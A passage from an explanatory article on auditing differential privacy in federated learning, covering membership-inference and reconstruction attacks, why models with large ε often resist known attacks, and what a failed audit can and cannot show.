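A reconstruction task in the NIST exercise also suggests that weak attacks can miss leakage. Attackers on the soybean data recovered less than 10% of the genes that identify individuals. In a second task, on dog data, accuracy reached 40% when attackers accounted for how the data encoded each gene. The datasets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

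Real clients also tend to be less exposed than the worst case. A proof must cover a client whose update is as long as the clipping norm and points in a direction that no other client's update shares. If a client's update is half as long as the clipping norm, its effect on that round's release corresponds to half the proven μ. CANIFE optimises a training example to approach the worst case, but it prepares that example on other data and cannot match every real update.

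Hiding the intermediate models made the largest difference in the Stack Overflow experiment. For the run with a proven ε of 100, the estimated ε fell from 89.4 to 1.18 when the attacker saw only the final model. No theorem guarantees such a reduction for deep networks in general, as explained in the section on hidden-state analysis.

The accounting itself can be loose. In the same experiment, the proven values do not reflect uncertainty about when a client took part, because Andrew and colleagues knew of no tight bound for shuffled clients. The remaining gap can be small when the accounting matches what the observer sees, as it was for Agrawal and colleagues.

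An auditor can separate these explanations by strengthening the attacker one step at a time. If the estimate jumps when the attacker gains access to every round, keeping those rounds secret was providing the protection. If it stays low even with full access and worst-case canaries, the proof is probably loose.

### The dispute over large ε

At ε = 200, differential privacy allows an outcome to become up to e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, times as likely when one record changes. This bound guarantees almost no privacy, yet models with such bounds often resist known attacks.

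*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) attributes this gap to what the attacker knows. The theorem covers an attacker who knows every record except one, but a practical attacker has only a rough idea of the rest of the data, and that uncertainty also hides the target. The paper defines a weaker guarantee, practical membership privacy, for this practical attacker.

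The exact average of 1,000 random bits, the earlier example of a release with no finite ε, shows the difference. For an attacker who knows only that the bits are fair coin flips, the average has a standard deviation of 0.016, and changing one person's bit moves it by 0.001. That corresponds to μ of about 0.06, which is strong protection. The protection disappears if the attacker learns the total of the other bits.

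*Stolen Memories* (2019) tests models with various values of ε against an attack that uses their internal workings, and concludes more cautiously that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

The exercise at ε = 200 supports the caution. The loss-based attack found no members at a low false positive rate, so an operator who had tried only that attack might have called the model safe. The combined attack found four of the 13. The attacker's uncertainty about the training data is also a poor safeguard in a small federation, because colluding clients know a large share of that data. It is a more plausible safeguard against an outsider who receives one model trained on hundreds of thousands of phones.

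Adding a little noise is therefore often worthwhile even when the resulting ε is large, but the protection depends on assumptions about the attacker. Those assumptions can fail after release, because someone may later attack the published model with a better method or more background data. Attacks are also getting easier to build. NIST reports that one entrant created a highly successful attack using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, at its default settings.

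### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack gives an upper limit on how well that attack works against that model, and the number of trials determines how precise the limit is. The result does not limit how well other attacks work, so an audit cannot prove a small ε. Lowering the noise because an audit found little leakage would mean relying on evidence about one attacker instead of a guarantee against every attacker.

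Audits can also miss rare failures. If a fault exposes one client in 10,000, an audit with 1,000 canaries has about a 90% chance of including none of the exposed ones. It would then give the same low ε as an audit of a system without the fault.

Andrew and colleagues compare trusting a low leakage estimate from an audit to trusting the cryptographic hash function SHA-3, which has no security proof but has withstood years of expert attacks. The comparison slightly overstates how much trust an audit deserves, because SHA-3 is one fixed function that everyone can study, whereas each training run has its own data, model and clients, and often only its operator has tried to attack it.
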